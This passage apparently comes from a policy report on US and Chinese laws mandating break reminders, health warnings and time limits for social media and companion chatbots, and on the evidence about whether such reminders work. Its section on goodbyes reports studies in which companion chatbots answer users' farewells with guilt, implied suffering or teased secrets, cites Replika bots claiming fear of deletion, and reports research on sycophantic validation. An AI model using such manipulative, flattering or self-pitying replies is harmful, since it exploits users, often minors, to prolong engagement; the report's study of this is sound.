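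The smaller one appears when the user first opens the platform each calendar day. It must fill at least 25% of the screen or window for at least 10 seconds, but the user can close it sooner by clicking an "X". The larger one appears after three hours of cumulative active use that day and at least once for every further hour. It must fill at least 75% of the screen for at least 30 seconds, and the user must not be able to skip it.

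The law prescribes the warning's wording and requires black text on a white background. It attributes the warning to the Surgeon General, the US government's chief public health spokesperson. The warning links social media to serious damage to mental health. It includes the caveat that some young people may benefit, but adds that social media "has not been proven safe" for them. The warning is not strictly a break reminder, because it doesn't suggest pausing. However, it leaves the user little else to look at for 30 seconds, so it interrupts use more than anything SB 243 requires.

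AB 56 also reverses SB 243's approach to age. The platform must show the warnings unless it has reasonably determined that the user is over 17. A company that makes no effort to learn its users' ages therefore has to warn everyone.

Because the law counts cumulative use, the dinner break pauses the count but doesn't reset it. If the teenager in the earlier example had spent the same hours on a feed, the small warning would have appeared at 4 p.m. and the large one at 7:15, 8:15 and 9:15 p.m., after three, four and five hours of active use. The law doesn't define "active", so a platform has to decide whether to count time when a video is playing but no one is watching.

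Each platform counts only the time spent on it, which limits the warnings' effect. A California Legislature analysis quotes former Surgeon General Vivek Murthy as saying that adolescents averaged 4.8 hours a day on social media in the summer of 2023. A teenager who spent all that time on one platform would see the large warning twice, for a minute in total. One who split it equally among three platforms would spend 1.6 hours on each and see only the small warnings. The three-hour threshold may come from a study, cited in the legislature's findings, that associated three or more hours of daily use with double the risk of poor mental health outcomes, but that study counted time across all social media.

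California's AB 56 became less intrusive as it advanced. An earlier version, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 56 (Bauer-Kahan)*, would have kept the large warning on screen for at least 90 seconds. Later Senate amendments limited the law to children and delayed its start until 2027.

Colorado's HB 24-1136, *Healthier Social Media Use by Youth* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), lets platforms either provide a function that informs users under 18 about the effects of social media on the developing brain and on health, or display timed notifications. Under the codified text, the notifications must appear after one cumulative hour on the platform within 24 hours, or during any use between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. They must then repeat at least every 30 minutes.

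The night-time trigger is unusual because it depends on the time of day as well as how long a child has been online. A child who opened the platform at 11 p.m. would get a notification even if they hadn't used it earlier that day. A child who scrolled from 8:30 to 11 p.m. would get the first notification at 9:30 and then at least one every half hour. The notifications go only to users who attest to being under 18, so a child who enters a false birth date to appear older gets none.

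Colorado's statute doesn't specify the wording of the pop-up notification or require it to suggest a break. Read literally, the statute requires the notification to carry the same health information as the alternative function, although the legislature's summary presents the two as separate options. The state's chief information officer was to supply sample messages and consider research on whether notifications work. Platforms' duty to comply was due to begin on 1 January 2026, but a court blocked it before then, according to the legal tracker Ungovr.

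The Minnesota Legislature's *Mental Health Warning Label* (2025) requires platforms to show a warning each time a user of any age opens them, starting 1 July 2026, but it has no timer. The warning stays up until the user leaves or acknowledges the potential for harm and chooses to continue. The number of warnings therefore depends on how often someone opens an app, so a person who scrolls for six hours in one session would see only one. The bill as introduced also called for a pop-up timer, which would have covered long sessions, but the enacted section's heading mentions only the label.

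The Minnesota Department of Health writes the label. Its original guidelines offered sample warnings, one of which included the question "Feeling worse after scrolling?" The current version, *Minnesota Social Media Mental Health Warning Label Guidelines*, replaces them with a single text. It begins with a notice that Minnesota requires the message, followed by a statement that "some studies" have linked too much social media use to anxiety, depression and other harms, and ends with the 988 crisis line. According to Ungovr in July 2026, the state has agreed not to enforce the law while a legal challenge by the trade group NetChoice is pending.

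The table sets out the requirements as enacted, including those that are not yet in force or that litigation has suspended.

| Law | Interval | Audience | Message | Can the user dismiss it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 243 | At least every 3 hours of "continuing" interactions | Known minors | Take a break; the chatbot is not human | No rule |
| New York: Article 47 | At the start (at most once a day) and at least every 3 hours | All users | The user is not communicating with a human | No rule |
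| Washington: HB 2225 | At the start and at least every 3 hours; hourly for minors | All users; the hourly notice is for known minors and chatbots directed to minors | The chatbot is not human | No rule |
| Oregon: SB 1546 | At least every 3 hours "of interaction" | Users the operator knows or has reason to believe are minors | Take a break; the output is artificially generated | No rule |
| China: Interim Measures, Article 18 | Every 2 hours of continuous use | All users | Pay attention to time spent | No rule |
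| California: AB 56, small warning | First access each day | Everyone not reasonably determined to be over 17 | Health warning in fixed words | Yes, by clicking an "X"; otherwise it stays for at least 10 seconds |
| California: AB 56, large warning | After 3 cumulative hours in a day, then at least hourly | Everyone not reasonably determined to be over 17 | Health warning in fixed words | No, for at least 30 seconds |
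| Colorado: HB 24-1136, notification option | After 1 cumulative hour in 24, or between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.; then at least every 30 minutes | Users who attest to being under 18 | No fixed wording; health information on a literal reading | No rule |
| Minnesota: section 325M.335 | Every time the user opens the platform | All users | Health warning and crisis resources | Only by acknowledging the potential for harm or leaving |

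## What reminders do to people's use

A break reminder shortens use only if several things happen in turn. The service has to show it, and the user has to notice it, accept that a break is a good idea and then stop. The user must also not make up the time later. Roughly:

minutes saved = P(shown) × P(noticed) × P(believed) × P(acted on) × (minutes the session would have gone on − minutes moved to later)

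Each probability applies only to the sessions that got through the previous step. If half the remaining sessions got through each of the four steps, one session in sixteen would end early.

Researchers have tested parts of this chain, mostly on phones, feeds and gambling sites, but apparently no one has tested all of it on a chatbot. *Digital Behavior Change Interventions for Digital Overuse*, a scoping review from September 2026, covered 32 studies of tools meant to reduce overuse. Ten used self-monitoring, six used nudges and five used friction (small deliberate obstacles).

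### How many sessions reach the trigger

No operator seems to have published the share of chatbot sessions that last three hours, the interval between reminders in SB 243. Character.AI users average about two hours a day, but that time may be spread over many short visits.

Conversations with general assistants can be very brief. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) analysed 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a site where visitors compare AI models, and only about 23% included a second question. Companion sessions are probably longer, since people testing models have little reason to linger, but it is unclear how much longer.

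Reminders that appear only after long sessions can be rare. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) studied a gambling site that showed a message after 1,000 consecutive slot games, or about an hour of play. Only 1.4% of sessions reached that point. Such reminders may still reach the people who most need them. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* cites a survey of 404 people that linked longer chatbot sessions to problematic use, and problematic use to loneliness, although lonely people may chat for longer.

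A timed reminder also needs a clock, which the language model may not have. According to *Before You Continue* (2026), widely used chat products appear to give the model at most the current date or time, not a timestamp for each message. A chatbot that delivers the reminder in its own dialogue, as China's rules allow, could therefore misjudge how long the user has been chatting. Timestamps alone don't solve this, because in the paper's tests of time-sensitive safety problems, models often calculated the elapsed time correctly but didn't consider whether it mattered. Running the timer in the app's ordinary code is safer.

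### Prompts that users can dismiss

The best-known figures on reminders for teenagers come from TikTok's internal research, which was summarized in a lawsuit by Kentucky's attorney general and exposed by faulty redactions in October 2024. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reported that TikTok tested a tool that, by default, prompted teenagers after 60 minutes of use a day. Their average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, a drop of 1.4%. One executive said TikTok's separate "break" videos were "not altogether effective" but useful as a talking point with policymakers.

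The complaint describes the time prompts as having a "negligible impact", according to Louisville Public Media (2024). It also alleges that TikTok judged the tool first by whether media coverage improved public trust, and planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10% (ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*). TikTok's spokesman replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context.

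Allyn and colleagues give no sample size or margin of error, so the true effect could be zero or somewhat larger than 1.5 minutes. Still, if teenagers averaged 108.5 minutes a day on the app, many must have passed the 60-minute mark and seen the prompt, and most of them carried on. The European Commission has also criticised TikTok's screen-time tools, in a case under the Digital Services Act.

In the gambling study, too, few players stopped when they saw the reminder. The site's original pop-up told players that they had played 1,000 games and asked whether they wanted to continue. It stayed in the centre of the screen until the player pressed a button, so hardly anyone can have missed it. Of the 11,232 sessions that reached it, 75 (0.67%) ended there. Auer and Griffiths then wrote a longer message, adding that few people play so many games, that the chance of winning doesn't rise with time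 and that a break often helps. With that text, 169 of 11,878 sessions (about 1.4%) ended at the pop-up.

The response roughly doubled with the new wording but stayed very small. Each version ran for three months on a sample of 800,000 sessions, and the old pop-up ended about one session in 10,700, compared with about one in 4,700 for the new one. Most of the players who stopped had also ignored the message on another occasion (83% with the old text and 71% with the new). The comparison is between two periods, without random assignment. It counts only people who quit at exactly 1,000 games, so it misses anyone who stopped a few games later because of the message.

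AB 56's large social media warning is hard to miss, but so was the slot-machine pop-up. The rule against skipping the warning may affect use more than the warning's size does, because it adds a delay.

OpenAI introduced break reminders in ChatGPT on 4 August 2025. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows a pop-up that asks whether "this is a good time for a break", with two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". According to Entrepreneur's *Is Your ChatGPT Session Going On Too Long?*, OpenAI didn't announce how often the reminders would appear. The company doesn't appear to have published any results since. It promised to keep adjusting the reminders so that they feel "natural and helpful". It presumably measures how users respond in order to do this, so the data for a first estimate of the reminders' effect on use probably exist.

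### Delays and limits that users set themselves

Tools that add a wait or hold people to a limit they set themselves have stronger effects. When users try to open an app they have chosen to use less, the app one sec shows a message, makes them wait briefly and then offers the option of not opening it. In a six-week field study of 280 users, people opened the chosen apps 57% less often. They decided not to open the app in 36% of attempts, and by the end they were making 37% fewer attempts than in the first week.

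A follow-up online experiment tested the tool's three parts separately with 500 people, who could watch or decline social media clips. The option to decline had the largest effect and the delay also helped, but the message asking people to reflect had no measurable effect. This counts against laws that require little more than a message. It also suggests that a break reminder should include a clearly labelled button that ends the session.

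There are reasons to discount the 57%: the participants had installed the app because they wanted to cut down, and its developer, Frederik Riedel, co-authored the research. *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues, 2024), a longer study of real users that Riedel also co-authored, again found fewer attempts to open the chosen apps. It also found that people periodically stopped using the tool, and that their overuse subsided quickly once they resumed.

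The most careful evidence on limits comes from Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's 2020 randomised trial of about 2,000 American adults, which they revisit in *Digital addiction* (2026). Everyone installed an Android app that recorded their screen time. The treatment group could also use it to set daily limits on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, and the app blocked anything that reached its limit. New limits took effect the next day, so people chose them before they were tempted to exceed them. Setting limits was optional, but 89% of the group did so. The treatment group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, and the effect did not fade.

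Use fell by about fifteen times as many minutes as in TikTok's test, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because this trial involved adults, several apps and a survey that guided people through choosing their limits. Allcott and colleagues expect that the limit feature alone would have reduced use by less. Access to limits raised their index of well-being by only 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If cutting 22 minutes a day makes so little measurable difference over a few weeks, cutting 1.5 minutes is unlikely to improve anyone's mental health noticeably.

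The experiment also randomly varied whether participants could extend a limit immediately, after a wait of two, five or 20 minutes, or not at all. The reasoning is that people feel an app's pull much less when deciding about a time 20 minutes away than about the next few minutes, so a delay leaves them free to continue but makes them choose in a calmer state. Allcott and colleagues have not yet published a comparison of these groups, and they call the right amount of friction an open question. They point out that Apple's and Google's built-in limits mostly allow an immediate override.

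A small laboratory trial suggests that a reminder can work well when it refers to the user's own limit. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes an experiment in which 59 students set a spending limit and then played a simulated slot machine. About 90% of those who saw a pop-up on reaching the limit kept to it, compared with 43% of those who saw none. Simulated play is a weak guide to behaviour at home, and a limit on spending may not work like a limit on time. Still, 90% is far higher than the 1.4% who stopped at a threshold chosen by the gambling site.

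When a player's time runs out on a gambling machine in Quebec, a pop-up covers the top third of the screen, and the player must either set a new limit of 15, 30, 45 or 60 minutes or cash out, according to *Effects of Prevention Messages for Electronic Gambling Machines on Behaviors and Cognitions*. A chatbot could similarly require users to set a new time limit or end the session, and SB 243 seems to permit this if the notice also includes the required messages.

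*Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites a systematic review which found that strict lockouts worked better than notifications but often frustrated users. Similarly, *Gradual Interventions* says that people ignore friction when there is too little and rebel when there is too much. Annoyed users in studies of voluntary tools uninstall the tool, but under a legal mandate they might instead move to another chatbot or enter a false age.

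Most of this evidence comes from adults who wanted to cut down, but the laws mainly concern minors. Allcott and colleagues found similar effects among participants under 30 but had no participants under 18. They suspect self-set limits may be less useful to adolescents, who may not yet have settled views on how much social media is good for them. According to an internal TikTok document, minors "do not have executive function to control their screen time".

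One response is to let parents set the limit. ITIF says lawmakers should not regulate time limits, but it wants platforms to include them in parental controls. This depends on parents finding and using the controls. The 89% uptake in the trial came after a guided set-up, and Allcott and colleagues observe that people rarely use the limits already on their devices, partly because companies bury them in menus.

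### Whether the time comes back

A user who stops at 10 p.m. and returns at 10:20 has taken a break but may not have reduced their total use. The slot-machine figures can't show whether gamblers did this, because they cover play only until the end of the session.

The trial of self-set limits also tested payments as a second treatment. For three weeks, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use, which fell by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments stopped, their use was still 12 minutes a day below the control group's. It should have risen above normal if they had merely postponed their scrolling. Allcott and colleagues conclude that social media use is habit-forming, so using less now makes it easier to use less later. The decline in attempts among one sec's users fits this explanation. Neither study rules out that people moved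 to other screens, since a phone app can't record what someone watches on a laptop.

The same may not hold for companion chatbots. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day randomised trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. But the researchers assigned participants to the companion, and people who seek one out may form stronger habits.

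### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

A user who accepts a reminder on a companion app faces another obstacle to leaving, because they often say goodbye to a character that can answer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first measured how often users say goodbye. Farewells appeared in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three sets of chat logs. The rate rose with the number of messages and passed 50% in some of the longest conversations, which a timed reminder would interrupt.

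They then tested six companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model playing the user exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said it was leaving. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to this goodbye were emotionally manipulative. Some made the user feel they were leaving too soon, and others implied that the chatbot would suffer or hinted at a secret it could share. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which has a wellness focus and operates as a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies, so developers can evidently build companions that don't do this.

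An experiment with 1,161 adults tested how a companion chatbot's reply to a goodbye affects how long people stay. Each person chatted for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. After the polite farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the polite one. Curiosity explained much of the response to the teasing message, and anger led some people to answer the more coercive ones. Enjoyment did not explain the difference. In a sample of those who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

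The largest delay was under a minute and a half. The participants were paid adults who were new to the chatbot, so the experiment can't show how a teenager who had been attached to a chatbot for months would react. Knox and colleagues cite reports of Replika chatbots that said they were hurt by, or afraid of, users leaving or deleting them. Such messages might delay an attached user for longer, or bring them back sooner.

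Companies also have little commercial reason to drop the most effective tactic, the teasing reply. In a further experiment with 1,137 adults, De Freitas and colleagues found that needy and coercive replies made people more inclined to abandon an app and criticise it to others, while teasing replies had neither effect. Washington's and Oregon's restrictions on replies that discourage minors from leaving therefore address a tactic that a timed notice can't. However, a rule covering only expressions of loneliness or abandonment could miss a chatbot that promises one more secret.

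### Telling users that the chatbot is not human

AI disclosures and break prompts work differently, even where a law such as SB 243 puts both into one notice. Break prompts are meant to change how long people stay, while disclosures are meant to change what people believe about the chatbot and therefore how attached they become to it.

Health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute the second mechanism in a February 2026 opinion paper. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they argue that people in relationships with chatbots already know their companions are not human and become attached anyway. Knowing this may even strengthen the attachment. People confide in a chatbot partly because it won't judge or tease them, and confiding tends to make them feel closer to it.

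Their second claim is that the reminder can harm users. Some users take comfort from a companion and are sad that it isn't human. Reminding isolated people of this while they are seeking support may make them feel more alone. In the most extreme cases, the researchers warn, it could contribute to suicidal thinking by stressing that the companion exists only in another reality. They cite one young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot there.

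The first claim has better support because it rests on several studies of users. The second is a plausible hypothesis that nobody seems to have tested, and a single message can't show that a reminder played any part in a death. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on when to send disclosures and when to hold them back, and on how best to phrase them (Michigan State University, 2026). They do not ask for an end to disclosures.

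Others recommend more disclosure. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI users published before the opinion paper, found lower well-being among people who revealed more about themselves in companion-style chats. It recommends that systems that encourage this kind of sharing state explicitly that the chatbot is not a person, has no feelings and can't replace human care. The finding is a correlation, and the study did not test whether the advice works.

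Another reply is that interrupting a lonely user may do little harm, because the comfort of chatting doesn't last. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which found that chatbot conversations can leave people lonelier. The 21-day trial with 183 people found no overall effect on loneliness, while De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which companions relieved it. Even if the French result is right, it concerns the effect of several weeks of use, whereas Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about the moment when the notice appears.

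Disclosure is also meant to protect people who are deceived, which their argument does not address. California's narrower rule for adults does this without requiring notices for most of the users they have in mind. The criticism applies more strongly to New York's rule because it requires repeated notices for everyone, including people who have known for months that they are talking to a chatbot.

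### Which features matter, and how to test them

The evidence is stronger for adding a delay and a clear way out than for changing the wording. A better message doubled the response rate on the gambling site, but only to 1.4%, and the message had no detectable effect in the one sec experiment. A short wait barely hinders a determined user and gives a hesitant one time to reconsider. There is some evidence that this also applies to chatbots, since *Worth the Wait?* found that slower first answers led to fewer follow-up questions. The effect was less certain later in a conversation. The estimate designed to separate cause from correlation was a drop of 1.6 percentage points when an answer took about 2.7 times as long, with a margin of error that included zero.

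Who sets the limit probably matters at least as much. The effects were large when people chose their own limits or target apps, and tiny when a company chose the threshold. Some of that gap exists because people who set limits already want to stop. A law can't make people want to stop, but it can require the service to ask users, or their parents, to choose a limit at the start. A fixed cap that families can't change, like China's curfews on games, doesn't depend on motivation.

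The statutes handle timing more crudely than any other feature of reminders. Auer and Griffiths review one experiment in which a pop-up worked better after 60 minutes of gambling than after 15, 30 or 45, and another that found no advantage in showing it at 30 minutes instead of 60. Nothing in the studies they review supports waiting three hours. The moment within a session matters too. *FocusBuddy* (2026), a study of prompts to take breaks from desk work, had only 20 participants, but eight complained of interruptions while they were concentrating. One participant ignored two prompts during a hard problem and acted on a third that came just after they had solved it. *Before You Scroll Again* reports that a system that adapts its timing has outperformed fixed rules. A companion app can detect a natural pause more easily than most software because users often announce one by saying goodbye.

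A decisive trial would have to randomly assign users of a real companion service. It could compare a reminder every three hours with an hourly one, a reminder followed by a two-minute wait, and a limit chosen by the user or a parent. Within each group, half the notices would include an AI disclosure and half would not, which would separate the effect of the disclosure from that of the break reminder. California's SB 243 combines the two, and operators can't withhold any part of the notice from users they know are minors, so comparisons that do this would have to run in a state without such a rule.

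The trial would need to record how many sessions reached the trigger, how long the notice stayed on screen, whether the user left within a few minutes, and how the chatbot replied to a goodbye. Researchers should also ask participants beforehand how long they mean to stay. *To Stop or Not to Stop* (Zheng and Choe, 2026) measures problematic phone use by the gap between intending to stop and carrying on, using data on both intentions and behaviour from 37 Android users. That measure would distinguish a reminder that helps people do what they intended from one that merely annoys them. Total use over the following day, including on other apps and devices, would show whether people made up the time later. Sleep, loneliness and distress matter more than minutes of use, and the researchers should report them separately for users who were lonely at the start.

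Such a trial would probably need an operator's cooperation. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs 16 × σ² / δ² people, where σ is the standard deviation of daily use and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. If the standard deviation is 100 minutes, a trial would need about 330 people per group to detect a fall of 22 minutes a day, and about 71,000 per group to detect a fall of 1.5 minutes, the size TikTok measured.

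## Default time limits and bans on engagement features

In September 2026, California added a default time limit to its break reminders for children who use companion chatbots. From July 2027, under Adam's Law, a child's session will end after an hour unless a parent has changed the setting. The law also restricts chatbots' memory, notifications and several kinds of reply that keep children talking. Other laws put comparable limits on social media feeds, but the best-known evidence on compulsory limits comes from video games in South Korea and China.

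### From a veto to Adam's Law

In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviours, including encouraging self-harm, engaging in sexually explicit interactions and putting validation of a child's beliefs above accuracy or safety. It also listed optimising engagement in a way that overrode the other safeguards, so it addressed the commercial incentive to maximise engagement much more directly than SB 243 does.

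The main dispute was over the words "not foreseeably capable". A language model can answer the same message in many ways, and no developer can rule out every bad reply. CCIA (2025), a technology trade association that led a coalition against the bill, asked Newsom to veto it, citing "vague and ambiguous definitions" and unreasonable knowledge standards. The coalition argued that developers of general-purpose chatbots could comply only by excluding everyone under 18. For example, ordinary advice about healthy eating might encourage disordered eating in a child with an undisclosed illness.

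Newsom called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent" but wrote that it "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. He promised to work on another bill in 2026. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on industry pressure. Companies did lobby against the bill, but its drafting was also a problem because the test made no allowance for a company that had taken reasonable precautions. Adam's Law later revived many of AB 1064's prohibitions but required only "reasonable measures" to prevent the behaviour.

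Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, then planned a ballot initiative, and OpenAI planned a rival one. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's version largely reflected existing law, while Common Sense Media's included new bans on the AI systems children could use. On 9 January 2026 the two organisations merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required age assurance, independent audits and parental controls, and prohibited chatbots from fostering emotional dependence or simulating romance with children, according to Common Sense Media (2026). The alliance was unexpected because OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill the year before, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

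Other advocates opposed the measure. In March, the privacy group EPIC (2026) joined a coalition that urged OpenAI to withdraw it, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it limited families' ability to sue. A critic quoted by LAist pointed out that if voters approved the measure, the legislature would need a two-thirds vote to change it. That is a serious drawback in a law about a technology that changes every few months. The sponsors needed 546,651 valid signatures to reach the November ballot, but they halted the campaign and the issue returned to the legislature.

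Child-safety groups broadly supported the resulting bill, SB 1119, though several wanted it to go further. Two of them, Parent Collective and the Children's Advocacy Institute, made their support conditional on amendments modelled on a recent New York bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee suggested that aligning the two bills would better meet requests to ban simulated intimacy, affection or friendship outright. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, objecting to the audits, the penalties and the definition of psychological harm. American Innovators Network, which represents startups, said the assessments and audits would be disproportionately expensive for small companies.

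OpenAI endorsed the bill in *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), a letter to Newsom that lists the provisions the company supports, including age checks, audits and tools for parents to limit use. The list does not mention the fixed time limits. OpenAI also distinguishes the bill from legislation on addictive feeds, arguing that AI is not social media.

The legislature amended the bill on 28 August, three days before the final votes. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reported that the changes narrowed when families could sue, and that it was unclear whether OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had influenced the changes. A person familiar with the matter denied that Altman and Newsom had spoken directly that week. The Assembly passed the bill 64 to 4 and the Senate passed it 39 to 0, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Newsom signed it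 on 10 September.

### The default settings

The enacted text published by GovBuddy keeps the one-hour and two-hour limits from the June draft. It changes the defaults for memory and notifications.

| Setting | June 2026 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Single session | One hour per conversation | One hour of continuous use |
| Daily total | Two hours | Two hours across all the operator's companion chatbots |
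| Memory of past conversations | Off, with deletion within 48 hours | Off, with a conditional exception from age 16 |
| Push notifications | Off during specified hours | Off at all times |

Only a parent or legal guardian can change these settings, and only through an account linked to the child's. They can adjust every setting, and the statute does not limit how many hours they may allow. They can also block a child under 16 from using the chatbot. If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay. An emancipated 17-year-old may therefore have no way to change them, because the law's definition of "parent" excludes the parents of emancipated minors.

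Adam's Law keeps its time limits in place unless a parent changes them, while most parental controls set no limits by default. Operators must also promote parental controls through reminders, updates and tutorials. This should help parents who want stricter settings, but it also gives companies a reason to show parents how to relax the limits.

The daily limit will probably matter more than the session limit. The 15-year-old in the earlier example chats from 4 p.m. to 6:50 p.m. and again from 7:05 to 9:55 p.m. SB 243 would require the operator to send one reminder at most. Adam's Law would require the chatbot to stop at 5 p.m., but it doesn't specify how long a pause must last before a new session can begin, so the teenager might be able to resume at 5:05. The two-hour daily limit would then block the teenager from 6:05 until the next day. Total use would fall from 5 hours 40 minutes to two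 hours, assuming the teenager didn't move to another company's chatbot.

The text also leaves operators to decide whether time spent reading a reply counts as chatting and when a day begins. On an app with many characters, an operator might treat each character as a separate chatbot with its own one-hour session. The daily limit prevents much abuse of that interpretation because it covers everything the operator controls.

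The limits also apply to schoolwork. Adam's Law uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which probably includes some general assistants, so a student could use up the day's allowance on an essay. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that fixed limits might suit some products but not a productivity assistant that "a 17-year-old" uses for school. It argued that operators should choose limits based on their own risk assessments. *OpenAI supports California’s bill to advance youth AI safety* (O’Leary, 2026) states that in any given week almost 90% of ChatGPT's teenage users rely on it to study, look things up, build skills or get work done.

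TechNet's objection is good, though a parent can address it by raising the limit. An exemption for homework would require the operator to classify every conversation, and a teenager can switch from algebra to a painful break-up in one message. TechNet's preferred solution would also let a company that benefits from longer use set the limit.

### Memory and notifications

Turning memory off weakens the child's relationship with the chatbot as well as the personalisation. The ban covers using past conversations in future ones, but not using information needed to keep the child safe, identify the user or apply preferences, including educational settings.

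The rule is less strict for users aged 16 and 17. Operators may store old conversations so that these users can resume them, as long as the operators don't use the records to build lasting profiles. The text also appears to let operators turn on memory by default for this group if they have effective controls to keep their safety measures from weakening. Such controls might stop the chatbot from recalling earlier talk about dangerous subjects, or limit the number of turns in a conversation.

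O'Leary argues that memory helps ChatGPT apply safeguards consistently and recognise worrying patterns. This is plausible, since several weeks of messages may reveal more than a single one. But the definition already exempts information needed for safety, so the argument doesn't justify remembering everything else. In its letter, OpenAI describes the bill as preserving responsible uses of memory for ages 13 to 17, but the special exception in the enacted text begins at 16.

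The notification rule became stricter over the summer. A chatbot that can't send "I miss you" to a locked phone has one fewer way to start a new session. The operator can comply without judging what any message means.

### Bans on particular replies

Adam's Law requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent their chatbots from engaging in fourteen kinds of conduct towards children. These include discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child return frequently, expressing romantic interest, and claiming a special understanding of the child. They also include encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, asking for purchases to maintain the relationship, and helping the child hide how much they use the chatbot.

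The rule on breaks is broader than Oregon's restriction on messages that simulate loneliness or abandonment, so it could also cover a chatbot that answers "goodbye" by hinting at a secret. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition complained that the June draft did not distinguish harmful conduct from ordinary, good-faith conversation. That distinction is hard to make when, for example, a tutoring chatbot suggests one last practice question before stopping. The "reasonable measures" standard reduces this problem because one ambiguous reply doesn't by itself put an operator in breach.

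The ban on flattery changed more. The June draft covered "excessively sycophantic" replies, defined as those that validated the user with the purpose or effect of optimising engagement and were likely to impair the user's autonomy. Industry groups called this subjective. The enacted law instead covers praise or flattery that is "disproportionate to the context".

A reader can apply the new test to a transcript without knowing why the company trained the model as it did. However, the test misses some harmful agreement. For example, if a teenager says that all their friends secretly hate them, a chatbot could agree without praising them. The Assembly committee cites a study by Stanford computer scientists in which AI answers validated deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than human answers did. In the same study, people came to trust the sycophantic AI more and wanted to use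 it again, which gives companies a reason to keep the behaviour.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy had asked legislators to ban unpredictable rewards, but they did not add the ban, which had also dropped out of SB 243. Adam's Law does not forbid a company from training a model to lengthen conversations. It prohibits dark patterns (designs that undermine a user's choices), but only in the controls and features that the law requires. An operator can therefore still try to keep users engaged within the two hours, as long as it takes reasonable measures against the listed conduct.

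### Risk assessments and audits

The law's broader duties may cover designs that its list of banned conduct omits. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess children's risk of physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. It must describe its tests, explain any decision to rely only on public benchmarks, and take reasonable steps to reduce each risk it identifies. It must also publish a child safety policy, but it need not publish the assessment.

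An August draft summarised by CalMatters would have required operators to ensure that their chatbots posed no unreasonable risk of these harms to minors. The enacted law omits that duty. Its duty to reduce risks covers those that the operator's own assessment has identified, so its effect depends heavily on how honestly the company looks for problems.

Independent audits are supposed to check this, but for chatbots already on the market the first is not due until 1 January 2029, with another every two years. An operator must also arrange an audit before releasing a major change that its own assessment shows would increase the risk to children. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, probably including most makers of specialist companion apps, are exempt until 2032.

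The statute contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on whether AB 1405, a bill on registering AI auditors, became law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that it did on 9 September, so the second version should apply. Under that version, the operator sends the attorney general a summary of the audit and publishes a shorter one. The attorney general can obtain the full report for cause but must keep it confidential. Parents and researchers will therefore learn the auditor's general conclusions without seeing most of the evidence.

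### The gap between the two California laws

Adam's Law deletes the clause containing SB 243's three-hour reminder and, according to Eichen and Leong, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The replacement duties begin on 1 July 2027, so the texts leave six months in which California requires no break reminder for children who use companion chatbots.

Two other protections for known minors lapse with the reminder: the duty to tell them that they are talking to AI even when no one would be misled, and the duty to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. The general AI disclosure and the crisis protocol remain. SB 300, which would have amended the same section, went to the inactive file on 30 August, according to CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026).

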